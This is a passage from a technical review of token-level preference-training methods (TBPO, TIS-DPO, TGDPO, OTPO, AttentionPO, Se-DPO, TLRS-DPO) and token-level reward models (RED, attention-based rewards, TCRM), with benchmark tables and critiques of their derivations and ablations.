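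The closest comparison in the table is between TDPO and TBPO-A. Both use the same log-ratios and the same kind of KL term, but TDPO sums them before making a single comparison, while TBPO-A makes a comparison at each position. TBPO-A scores 2.32 points higher with Mistral and 2.59 points higher with Llama. This favours per-position comparison, although the methods also differ in their loss, averaging and treatment of longer responses.

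In an ablation with Llama, setting w_t to 1, which removes the correction, lowered the average to 68.37. This is 2.13 points above DPO but only 0.46 above TDPO, so removing the correction eliminates most of TBPO's lead over TDPO. The result supports the paper's emphasis on differing prefixes. However, TBPO-A does just as well as TBPO-Q without measuring the value of a prefix, which makes it less likely that the correction works by measuring that value.

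In the other ablation, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10 percent of the training pairs. The averages fell by about 2.9 points, to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A, slightly below TDPO trained on clean labels. They conclude that TBPO is not brittle to moderate noise. But they didn't train DPO or TDPO on the same noisy labels, so it is unclear whether copying a wrong label to every position does more damage than using it once.

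### Tests with language models as judges

The judge-based results point the same way. On MT-Bench, Nguyen and colleagues compared TBPO-Q with three other methods over 160 answers each:

| Opponent | Win rate, Llama 3 70B as judge (%) | Win rate, Mistral-Large as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.44 | 76.88 |
| TDPO | 66.25 | 67.81 |
| TIS-DPO | 70.00 | 71.88 |

The judges agreed on 70.6 percent of individual verdicts and ranked the opponents in the same order. These margins are large enough to be informative even with 160 answers, and direct comparisons avoid some of the weakness of MT-Bench's ten-point scores.

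The test on Anthropic HH separates the methods less well. Each model answered 200 held-out prompts, and a judge compared its answers with the dataset's preferred responses. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A won 96.0 percent of the time, TDPO 90.5 percent and DPO 87.5 percent. But the supervised model, which had no preference training, won 86.5 percent of the time, so the preferred responses were easy to beat, and TBPO-A's lead over TDPO was 11 prompts. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, TBPO-A also came first, but the supervised model scored above both DPO and TDPO.

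TBPO gave shorter answers than the other methods on these prompts and on 200 Reddit summarisation posts from a dataset it hadn't trained on. It also had the highest length-controlled win rates on both, so a preference for long answers can't explain its lead. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, its answers were more varied than those of the other preference-trained models. Nguyen and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard scores, which would have made TBPO easier to compare with other preference-training methods.

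## Weighting tokens inside the DPO loss

TBPO gives every position its own comparison. A smaller change keeps DPO's single comparison and lets some tokens count for more than others in each response's total. If ω_{w,t} and ω_{l,t} are the weights on the two responses' tokens at position t, the margin becomes

$$m_\omega = \beta\Big[\sum_t \omega_{w,t}\,\ell_{w,t} - \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\,\ell_{l,t}\Big],$$

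where ℓ is again a token log-ratio, and the loss is still −log σ(m_ω). With every weight at 1, this is DPO. It remains a decomposed response-level model, and the weights only determine how the label's effect divides among the tokens.

### How a weight changes the gradient

If the weights stay constant during an update, descending the gradient moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m_\omega)\left[\sum_t \omega_{w,t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_{w,t}) - \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_{l,t})\right].$$

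In the 20-dollar shirt example, with β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the gradient of the right price, "15", by +0.05 and that of the wrong price, "25", by −0.05 at the start of training. Raising the weight of "25" to 3 changes its multiplier to −0.15 and leaves the multiplier of "15" at +0.05.

The effect fades later in training. When the log-ratios are +4 and −6, the weighted margin is 0.1 × (4 + 3 × 6) = 2.2, compared with 1.0 under DPO. The pair looks nearly fitted, so the coefficient that all its tokens share is 0.010 instead of DPO's 0.027. The multiplier for "25" is then −0.030, hardly stronger than DPO's −0.027, and the one for "15" is only +0.010. A heavily weighted token also needs to move less to produce the same margin. For example, "25" contributes 0.6 at a log-ratio of −6 with a weight of 1, but at −2 with a weight of 3. A large weight therefore moves a token faster at first but can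 leave it closer to the reference model.

A positive weight can change the size of a token's push but not its direction. Giving correct arithmetic in a rejected answer a weight of 0.2 removes four-fifths of the penalty, but the rest still lowers the token's probability. Weights can also stop the pushes on a shared opening from cancelling. If "5" has a weight of 1 in the preferred answer and 0.5 in the rejected one, it gets a net upward push of 0.025 at the start of training, although the label contains no information about it.

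The total weight also matters, because doubling every weight is the same as doubling β. DPO gives a longer response a larger total because it has more tokens. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* that several remedies for length bias are weighting schemes. SimPO, which also drops the reference model, gives each token a weight of one over the response's length. SamPO keeps a random sample of the longer response's tokens, and LDDPO reduces the weights of tokens beyond the shorter response's length. None of these weights depends on what a token means, so a method designed to find important tokens should have to outperform equal weights with the same totals.

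### Weights from other trained models

TIS-DPO compares two versions of the language model, one biased towards good responses (π⁺) and one towards bad responses (π⁻). A token's weight depends on how much more likely it is under the good version:

$$\omega_t = \exp\left(\mu\,\text{clip}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right).$$

The clip keeps the log-ratio between −0.5 and 1.5, and μ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. A token that is e times as likely under π⁺ gets a weight of 2.7 in a preferred response and 0.37 in a rejected one. Liu, Bai and colleagues (*TIS-DPO*, 2024) derive the exponential from importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights data from one distribution so it can be used in place of data from another. They argue that DPO would be most stable if every token in a response had the same expected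 reward, and they choose weights that bring real data closer to that ideal.

TIS-DPO builds the two contrasting versions of the model in one of three ways. TIS-DPO(P) gives one model opposite prompts, such as instructions to be a harmless or a harmful assistant, and needs no extra training. TIS-DPO(S) fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. TIS-DPO(D) trains one copy with DPO on the original preference labels and another on swapped labels.

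The DPO version, TIS-DPO(D), worked best. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. It rated 96.7 percent of answers safe for TIS-DPO(D), 89.6 percent for TIS-DPO(S), 75.9 percent for TIS-DPO(P) and 74.4 percent for DPO, with little change in helpfulness. Setting every weight in TIS-DPO(D) to 1 lowered its figure to 74.9 percent, so the weights account for nearly all of the gain. TIS-DPO(P), the prompt version, had a larger lead over DPO when the model had generated the training responses itself, with 68.3 percent against 49.8 percent.

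It is less clear that the weights help by finding the right tokens. With these clip limits, they range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. The preferred response can therefore have much more total weight. As in DPO-Shift, this favours raising its probability over lowering that of the rejected response. Rescaling the weights so that both responses have the same total would separate this effect from the choice of tokens. The gain may also be specific to safety. On the general benchmarks of Nguyen and colleagues, TIS-DPO beat DPO by only about half a point and took three times as long to train.

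TGDPO needs one earlier model instead of two. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with ordinary DPO and compute each token's implicit reward, r̂. They then train a second model from the original starting point with weights

$$\omega_{w,t} = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_{w,t}, \qquad \omega_{l,t} = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_{l,t}.$$

The method requires an extra full DPO run, plus computing the token rewards. If the earlier model gave "15" and "25" the log-ratios of +4 and −6 from the example, their weights would be 1.2 and 1.3 with β at 0.1 and α at 0.5. A token with a negative reward in a preferred response gets a weight below 1. A weight of 0.8, for example, still pushes the token's probability up, though less than DPO would, whereas Zhu and colleagues write that such weighting progressively lowers it.

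The experiments covered three small instruction-tuned models, one of them with two different reward models ranking the training responses. In win rate without length control, TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. It was also much less sensitive to overtraining. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss stopped falling lowered DPO's Arena-Hard win rate from 30.4 to 17.9 percent, while TGDPO's was 34.3 percent.

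These results are puzzling because the weights in the strongest run should be so close to 1 that TGDPO is nearly the same as DPO. That run used α = 0.5 and token rewards from a DPO model with β = 0.01. By the published formula, a token in a preferred response would need a log-ratio of 20, a nearly 500-million-fold rise in probability, to reach a weight of 1.1, so almost all the weights should be smaller adjustments than that. Either the code scales the rewards differently or some other setting explains much of the gain, so it is worth plotting the weights before training with this method.

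### Weights from comparing the two responses

OTPO gives more weight to content that both responses share. Li and colleagues reason that there are many ways to phrase an answer, so whatever appears in both responses is probably what the prompt asked for. They find it with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The cost of matching token i of the preferred response to token j of the rejected one is the distance between their last-layer hidden states, M_ij. The transport plan Γ minimises

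$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\big[\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^\top\mathbf{1},\mathbf{1})\big].$$

The middle term spreads the matches over several tokens, and the last keeps each token's total near DPO's weight of 1. A token with no close counterpart gets a smaller weight. Summing Γ over j gives the weights for the preferred response, and summing over i gives those for the rejected one. OTPO then rescales both sets so that each adds up to the length of the shorter response. The matching takes little time compared with running the language model, and OTPO doesn't require training an extra model.

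The ablation by Li and colleagues with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts separates the transport weights from the equal totals:

| Weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.14 | 51.52 | 2168 |
| Equal within each response, with equal totals | 52.60 | 46.36 | 1796 |
| Transport, with totals equal to each response's length | 48.51 | 52.12 | 2167 |
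| Transport, with equal totals (OTPO) | 53.37 | 47.58 | 1791 |

Equalising the two responses' total token weights produced 4.46 of OTPO's 5.23-point gain in length-controlled win rate. Transport weights added the other 0.77 points, and they added only 0.37 when the totals matched DPO's. Both differences favour transport weights, but most of the gain here comes from correcting for length rather than from token-level credit assignment.

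OTPO's emphasis on shared content also makes more sense for answers written independently, where an irrelevant digression may be the largest difference. It suits the shirt example less well, because the shared words' pushes largely cancel and the preference depends entirely on the one token that differs.

AttentionPO asks the starting model to compare the two responses and measures where it looks. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Both responses go into a prompt that asks which is better, and the model answers with a single letter. Huang and colleagues record how much attention that letter pays to each response token in the last layer, average over the attention heads, and repeat with the responses in the opposite order. After normalisation, the attention a_t sums to 1 over each response, and the weight is

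$$\omega_t = |y|\,a_t.$$

The average weight is thus 1, so each response has the same total weight as in DPO. The first token usually attracts a lot of attention regardless of what it is, so the method resets its weight to 1. The method needs two extra forward passes per pair. The tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "True", "False" and "Neutral", and, for the instruction-tuned model, parts of negations such as "doesn't". These are plausible places for an answer to be right or wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether attention explains a model's output, and they don't rely on the claim that it does.

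Their results depend on the starting model:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised only | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised only | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

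AttentionPO gained 11 points on Arena-Hard with one model and lost two with the other, and the pattern was reversed on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. A real improvement in credit assignment should be more consistent. A surprisingly strong alternative in the same experiments had the model divide each response into parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5. This raised Arena-Hard to 61.41 percent and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 to 57.95 percent. This version used only about 10,000 pairs, because the model often failed to reproduce the responses accurately, though it trained on them for up to five epochs.

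### Weights that change during training

All the weights so far stay fixed throughout the run. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object that the tokens a DPO model treats as important change as it learns. When they ranked tokens by the size of their implicit rewards, only 56 percent of the top tokens early in training were still at the top late in training. Their method recomputes each token's weight at every step from two quantities:

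$$\omega_t = \frac{f_\phi(|\hat r_t|,\,H_t)}{\text{mean over the response}}.$$

Here r̂_t is the token's current implicit reward, H_t is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, and f_φ is a small network. Entropy is high when the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens. The reasoning is that a large implicit reward indicates an important token only if it isn't mostly noise. To minimise the variance of the margin for a given amount of signal, the best weight is the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Zhao and colleagues can't observe either quantity, so they use the implicit reward in place of the true reward and entropy in place of the noise variance. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward fluctuated across later checkpoints.

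For the first 4 percent of training, all the weights are 1, because the implicit rewards start at zero. After that, the network trains together with the language model. Both inputs come from forward passes that DPO already makes, so the extra cost is small. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reward model ArmoRM ranking the training responses, the results were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
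|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Se-DPO with weights frozen after warm-up | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The comparison with frozen weights is the most informative, and it favours updating them. But the MT-Bench score fell one point below the untrained model's, which is a large drop even for MT-Bench. The scores for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so they probably come from separate experiments.

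The method is also sensitive to when the weighting begins. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the default warm-up gave 28.8 percent on Arena-Hard, against 23.2 for DPO. Starting immediately gave 22.1 and waiting until 20 percent through training gave 22.8, both slightly worse than DPO.

The small network also trains on the preference loss, so it can enlarge the margin by moving weight onto tokens that already favour the right response, without improving the language model. Fixing the average weight at 1 doesn't prevent this. There is also an error in the derivation. Zhao and colleagues define a token's weight as β/β_t, where β_t is the strength of its own KL penalty, so that important tokens can move further from the reference model. Their solution for the reward multiplies the log-ratio by β_t, so the loss should divide the log-ratio by the weight, but it multiplies by it instead. As the shirt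 example showed, a heavier token then needs less movement to account for the same reward. Huang and colleagues interpret the same kind of loss as a tighter constraint on important tokens, which matches the mathematics.

### Penalising rejected tokens that gain probability

TLRS-DPO leaves DPO's weights at 1 and adds a penalty. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, look for tokens in the rejected response that have become more likely than under the reference model. Each token's risk is g(ℓ_{l,t}), where g is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is

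$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TLRS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha_k}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega} g(\ell_{l,t}).$$

The set Ω contains the tokens whose risk exceeds the response's median risk by a chosen multiple of the typical deviation from that median, and α_k grows during training. The added term pushes the probabilities of risky tokens down harder, although Ji and Wan describe the method as down-weighting these tokens.

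Suppose the model has learned from other pairs to write "25% of 20 is 5", and that clause appears in a rejected answer. Its tokens have positive log-ratios because they are correct, so TLRS-DPO may penalise them. The threshold can also fail to separate risky tokens from the rest. If ReLU sets the risk of more than half the tokens to zero, the median and the typical deviation are both zero, so every token qualifies. Averaging over the whole response then dilutes the penalty on the few risky tokens.

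The reported results are still strong. TLRS-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 58.7 percent to 70.6 percent, and accuracy on GSM8K from 58.3 percent to 67.5 percent, using about 5 percent more GPU time. TIS-DPO reached 67.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.4 percent on GSM8K.

Ji and Wan also swapped the labels on 20 percent of the training pairs. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 2.9 for TLRS-DPO, 5.4 for TIS-DPO and 8.7 for DPO. They attribute TLRS-DPO's smaller drop to updates that affect only the high-risk tokens, but the DPO term still pushes every token of a mislabelled pair in the wrong direction, so that can't be the whole explanation. The penalty may help by limiting how far the model can raise the probability of any token that often appears in rejected responses. Unlike the TBPO experiments, this comparison includes DPO under the same noise.

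### The normalising terms under unequal weights

In the token-level derivation of DPO, each prefix has its own normalising term, its value, and these terms cancel along a response. This still works when a weight depends on nothing but the prefix, as it would if weights simply declined with position. Replace β with βω(s) in the penalty at each prefix, and the best model satisfies

$$\beta\,\omega(s_t)\,\ell_t = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

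The values cancel along the response as before. The trouble starts when different tokens at the same prefix have different weights. Solving the problem again adds another term to the right-hand side,

$$\beta\,\big[\bar\omega(s_t) - \omega_t\big],$$

where ω̄(s_t) is the average weight of the tokens the best model would write at that point. These gaps don't add up to zero over a response, and they differ between the preferred response and the rejected one. TIS-DPO, TGDPO and Se-DPO all base the weight on the token itself. In OTPO and AttentionPO, it depends on the rest of the response and on the response it is paired with, so the same prefix can have different weights in different pairs.

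TGDPO gets around this by changing the problem. Instead of multiplying the penalty by the weight, Zhu and colleagues divide the token's reward by it, and they treat each prefix as a separate problem whose prefixes come from a fixed dataset. That problem has an exact solution, which they prove:

$$r(s_t,y_t) = \beta\,\omega_t\,\ell_t + \beta\,\omega_t\log Z(s_t).$$

Treating the prefixes separately is a simplification, since the model's own earlier choices determine which prefixes it reaches. It also stops the log Z terms from cancelling along the response. The difference between the two responses' totals therefore includes a remainder, δ, and the preference probability is σ(m_ω + δ). Because δ doesn't depend on the model being trained and the logistic function is increasing, Zhu and colleagues conclude that maximising σ(m_ω) is equivalent to maximising σ(m_ω + δ), and they drop δ from the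 loss.

The theorem is correct for one label on one pair, where a larger margin is always better, but it doesn't carry over to a dataset. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 73 percent prefer A, so that the log-odds are 1. If δ is 2, the margin should settle at −1, but without δ it settles at +1 and the model learns to favour A too much. Even with one label per pair, dropping δ changes how strongly each pair affects the shared parameters. The step from the exact solution to the trainable loss is therefore an assumption.

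AttentionPO treats the response as a whole, replacing DPO's log-probability with a weighted one, |y| Σ a_t log π(y_t | s_t). Only one normalising term then appears, and it cancels because it depends only on the prompt. However, the resulting model is no longer the exact solution. The objective averages over responses from the ordinary model, while the penalty uses the weighted probabilities, so the two no longer combine into a KL divergence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their solution "near-optimal".

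They support that description with a proof that the total variation distance between their solution and the true optimum is at most proportional to √δ, where δ is now the largest amount by which any weight differs from 1. This distance never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. For responses of 269 tokens, the average length of the preferred ones, and token log-ratios of at most 1, the bound is below 1 only if every weight is within about 0.1 percent of 1, but the largest weight in a typical response was about 33. The proof also relies on both solutions being close to ordinary DPO's, so the bound is informative only when the weights have little effect.

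The single normalising term is also a problem because it sums over every possible response to the prompt, and each response needs weights before it can be included. In AttentionPO, a response gets weights only when it is paired with another response, and a different pairing would give it different weights. The loss can still be useful, but it does not assign each response the single fixed score that the Bradley-Terry model requires.

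The remaining methods handle the problem more briefly. TIS-DPO starts from TDPO's formula and keeps a KL term for each prefix, multiplied by the weight of the token that follows it in the response. This would be exact if every token that could follow a prefix had the same weight. Removing the term lowered the share of safe answers only from 96.7 to 95.3 percent, so the theory behind it matters little to the result. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that the terms don't cancel in Se-DPO and call the loss an approximation.

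### Whether the weights add information

TGDPO, Se-DPO and the trained versions of TIS-DPO appear circular because their weights come from the same response-level labels that the final model learns from. Those labels don't determine the reward of each token, and a model trained on them can't recover the missing information.

The objection is weaker against AttentionPO, OTPO and TIS-DPO(P), because they rely on what the model learned before preference training. If the model has already learned which phrases are dangerous, these methods can use that even when no label marked a specific phrase, though what the model learned may be inaccurate.

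The best defense of the circular methods is that weights can add an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a thousand pairs about discounts, for example, wrong prices might appear mostly in rejected answers, while correct sums appear in both chosen and rejected ones. A DPO model trained on these pairs consistently lowers the probability of the wrong prices, while the log-ratios of the correct sums stay near zero. Weights from that model then concentrate the next run on the prices. The labels already contained this pattern, but it couldn't be seen in a single pair. However, if the first model learned that confident phrases tend to win, its weights will strengthen that harmful shortcut too.

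We can't determine by reasoning alone which of these effects is larger, and the experiments so far are hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues trained TGDPO with token rewards from two DPO models of different quality, whose own win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 34.8 and 41.7 percent. The resulting models scored 42.8 and 43.9. They interpret this as robustness to poor token rewards, but it could equally mean that the details of the weights matter little. The source of the token rewards made a big difference when training started from a supervised model. TGDPO then reached 12.8 percent with rewards from DPO and 26.9 percent with rewards from SimPO, which scored 16.4 by itself. Because SimPO's rewards don't involve a reference model, their scale probably differs too, so this experiment may have changed the size of the weights as well as their pattern.

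When Liu and colleagues tried random weights in TIS-DPO, the share of safe answers fell sharply to 21 percent. But they drew the weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter were negative and pushed their tokens in the wrong direction. A fairer control would shuffle each response's own weights among its tokens, which would keep their total and spread the same and change only which token gets which weight. Dutulescu and colleagues also included random-weight controls for GAW-PO, which takes its weights from gradients.

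## Training reward models that score every token

Token weights in DPO change how much one preference label affects each token in a pair of responses. RLHF has a separate reward model, so a developer can instead train that model to score each token and pass the scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm. The labels used to train the reward model can still compare whole responses.

### Why an ordinary reward model's earlier outputs mean little

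The loss for an ordinary reward model uses only the output at the last token. If a response contains an error at token 40, the network may well encode it in the hidden state there, because later positions can draw on that state. But the loss doesn't require that information to be in a form the output layer can read before the response ends.

Nikulkov tested whether reward models could pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 92.6 percent of the time from whole responses but 51.1 percent from halves, barely better than chance. Some of that drop is unavoidable because two responses can be equally good up to the middle, but a model trained with a different loss did far better on the same halves. The ordinary model's score also changed by about 3 points from one token to the next (the root of a mean squared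 change of 9.18). Between two finished responses, a 3-point gap means a 0.95 probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

### Learning token rewards under one comparison

The most direct remedy is to include the token outputs in the loss. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, combines the rewards into one score per response, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the scores. This is a decomposed response-level model. For rankings of more than two responses, the paper uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining response and reduces to Bradley-Terry for a pair.

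Adding up positive rewards favours long responses. Ten tokens with a reward of 0.5 total 5.0, while six better tokens with a reward of 0.7 total only 4.2. Yang and colleagues therefore also try an average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum:

$$e_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad e_{\text{max}} = C\,\kappa \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{r_t/\kappa}.$$

T is the response's length, C is the mean length of the responses being compared, and κ is a temperature, set to 2. The soft minimum replaces κ with −κ. The idea behind the maximum is that one key word can sometimes determine a text's quality.

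The average removes the length bias, but by these formulas the soft maximum and soft minimum do not. At κ = 2, doubling the length of a response adds 2 log 2, or about 1.39, to the soft maximum before multiplying by C, while the rewards can change it by at most 1. A response twice as long as the other therefore always scores higher under the soft maximum and lower under the soft minimum, whatever its token rewards.

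The choice of how to combine token rewards made a small difference. On news summaries from the XSum dataset, a small T5 model scored 33.6 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, using the average or the soft minimum, 33.3 using the sum and 32.5 using the soft maximum. The language model was trained on existing summaries and used the token rewards only as relative weights within each one, so a bias towards length could do little harm. The bias could do more harm in PPO, which adds up the rewards across a response.

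Yang and colleagues also tested granularity directly by replacing the learned token rewards with one learned reward per response. Their method then lost most of its advantage over the baselines and became less stable. A January 2025 update to the paper adds PPO results for larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, token rewards gave 49.3 percent on Arena-Hard, against 36.6 for a single reward per response, and 45.8 against 40.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. With a supervised Llama 3 8B, token rewards gave 26.0 on Arena-Hard, against 18.7. These are large gains, though the same group has since moved to rewarding segments because it considers single tokens too fine.

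### Dividing a finished score by attention

Other methods leave the reward model alone and divide up its final score afterwards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use attention, as AttentionPO does for DPO. They record how much attention the reward model's last position pays to each response token in the last layer, average over attention heads, and rescale the results α_t to sum to 1. Token t then receives

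$$\hat r_t = b\,\alpha_t\,r_\phi(x,y) + (1-b)\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T],$$

where the last factor is 1 at the final token and 0 elsewhere, and b sets how much of the score to spread. The attention weights come from a pass the reward model makes anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping. Strictly, the weights depend on the finished response, so they don't define a potential for a prefix that could continue in several ways. But the best model is still the same, because every finished response earns the same total reward as before.

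Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose "25% of 20 is 5, so it costs 25" scores −2, and the reward model puts 60 percent of its attention on the wrong price and 10 percent on the correct "5". The price gets a reward of −1.2 and the "5" gets −0.2, so the correct arithmetic is still penalised.

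The sign is also arbitrary. Adding 3 to every score would leave all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, but this answer would score +1 and the wrong price would earn +0.6, more than any other token. PPO's value model can learn to subtract such an offset, but nothing in the token rewards removes it.

The experiments compared attention with a useful control that spreads the score evenly over all tokens. The figures are average rewards during training:

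| Task | One reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarisation | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens accounts for 0.66 points of the 0.77-point gain, although it uses no information about which tokens matter. It also kept training stable on film reviews of up to 160 tokens, where PPO with a single final reward often failed. So much of the benefit comes from rewarding the model earlier, whether or not the rewards go to the right tokens. A language model judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one 69 percent of the time, but there was no such comparison with a model trained on evenly spread rewards.

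*SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough proxy for importance. It divides credit among segments of text using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that rewards each member of a group according to its average contribution.

### Differences between prefix scores

RED, a method from Li and colleagues, credits each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score. Token t's reward is v_t − v_{t−1}, where v_t is the model's output after token t, v_0 is its output after the prompt alone, and v_T is the final score. Tokens in the same response can therefore receive rewards of opposite signs.

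The obvious worry is that RED reads these numbers from an unmodified reward model, whose intermediate outputs may be close to noise. To see how much that matters, add up the rewards from token t to the end:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}(v_k - v_{k-1}) = v_T - v_{t-1}.$$

Without RED, an algorithm that counts later rewards in full would credit token t with the final score, v_T. RED subtracts v_{t−1} from this. Because v_{t−1} was already fixed when the language model chose token t, subtracting it changes the variance of the update but not its average direction. The updates become less noisy if v_{t−1} predicts the final score well, but noisier if v_{t−1} is meaningless, unless a value model learns to cancel it.

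Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on questions from the Nectar dataset. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the supervised model it started from:

| Base model | Method | Mean reward | GPT-4 wins (%) | GPT-4 losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
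| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

RED raised the reward in every case. It clearly helped only the oldest model in GPT-4's judgments, since wins and losses rose by about the same amount for the other two. Attention-based rewards did worse than ordinary PPO here, with mean rewards of −0.43 for LLaMA and 2.48 for Llama 3.

The researchers also added random noise to the token rewards, with the same spread as the rewards, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat ordinary PPO. They take this as evidence that redistribution needn't be accurate to be useful. By the argument above, this noise couldn't have changed the average direction of the updates, so the result is weak evidence of whether RED's original rewards credited the right tokens.

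### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), came out of Meta in April 2026. It trains the intermediate outputs to mean something specific: the final score to expect, given the text so far. It adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, for both responses in each pair. The first, lookahead consistency, compares every earlier output with the final one:

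$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{t<T}\big(v_t - \text{sg}[v_T]\big)^2.$$

The second, smoothness, compares neighbouring outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{t}\big(v_{t-1} - \text{sg}[v_t]\big)^2.$$

Here sg again marks quantities that gradients don't pass through, so each term only moves the earlier output towards the later one. The main experiments used weights of 0.01 for lookahead consistency and 0.1 for smoothness. The architecture and labels stay the same.

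Lookahead consistency leads to expected values because of a basic property of squared error. Suppose three out of four continuations of a prefix end with a score of 2 and the fourth with −2. The model has to give the prefix one number c before it knows which continuation will follow. For any c,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_T - c)^2\big] = \text{Var}(v_T) + \big(\mathbb{E}[v_T] - c\big)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best choice is the mean, which is 1 in this case.

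Training for smoothness leads to the same answer one step at a time. Just before the last token, the best output is the mean final score of responses that continue from that point. One token earlier, it is the mean of those means, which is again the mean final score, and so on back to the start. Without the stop-gradient, each output would also be pulled towards the one before it, and would settle halfway between the previous output and the expected next one.

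Nikulkov points out that lookahead consistency and smoothness are the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. When the only reward comes at the end, the value of a prefix is its expected final reward, so a reward model trained this way also serves as its own value model. Lookahead consistency fits each value to the outcome that followed, which is Monte Carlo learning, and smoothness fits it to the next value, which is temporal difference learning.

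The proofs describe the best possible function, and a trained network only approximates it. A preference dataset seldom contains two continuations of the same long prefix, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes. It is also trained to predict its own final score, including any errors in that score. Nikulkov found that when an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so these intermediate scores were too low. If they were exact expectations, they would equal the final score on average.

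### Accuracy halfway through a response

The main test used about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, with a tenth held out. The comparison included implicit rewards, for which Nikulkov trained a model with a DPO-style loss, a method known as ImplicitPRM, and scored each prefix by the sum of its token log-ratios. Each cell gives the accuracy on whole responses and then on first halves, in percent:

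| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Implicit rewards | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
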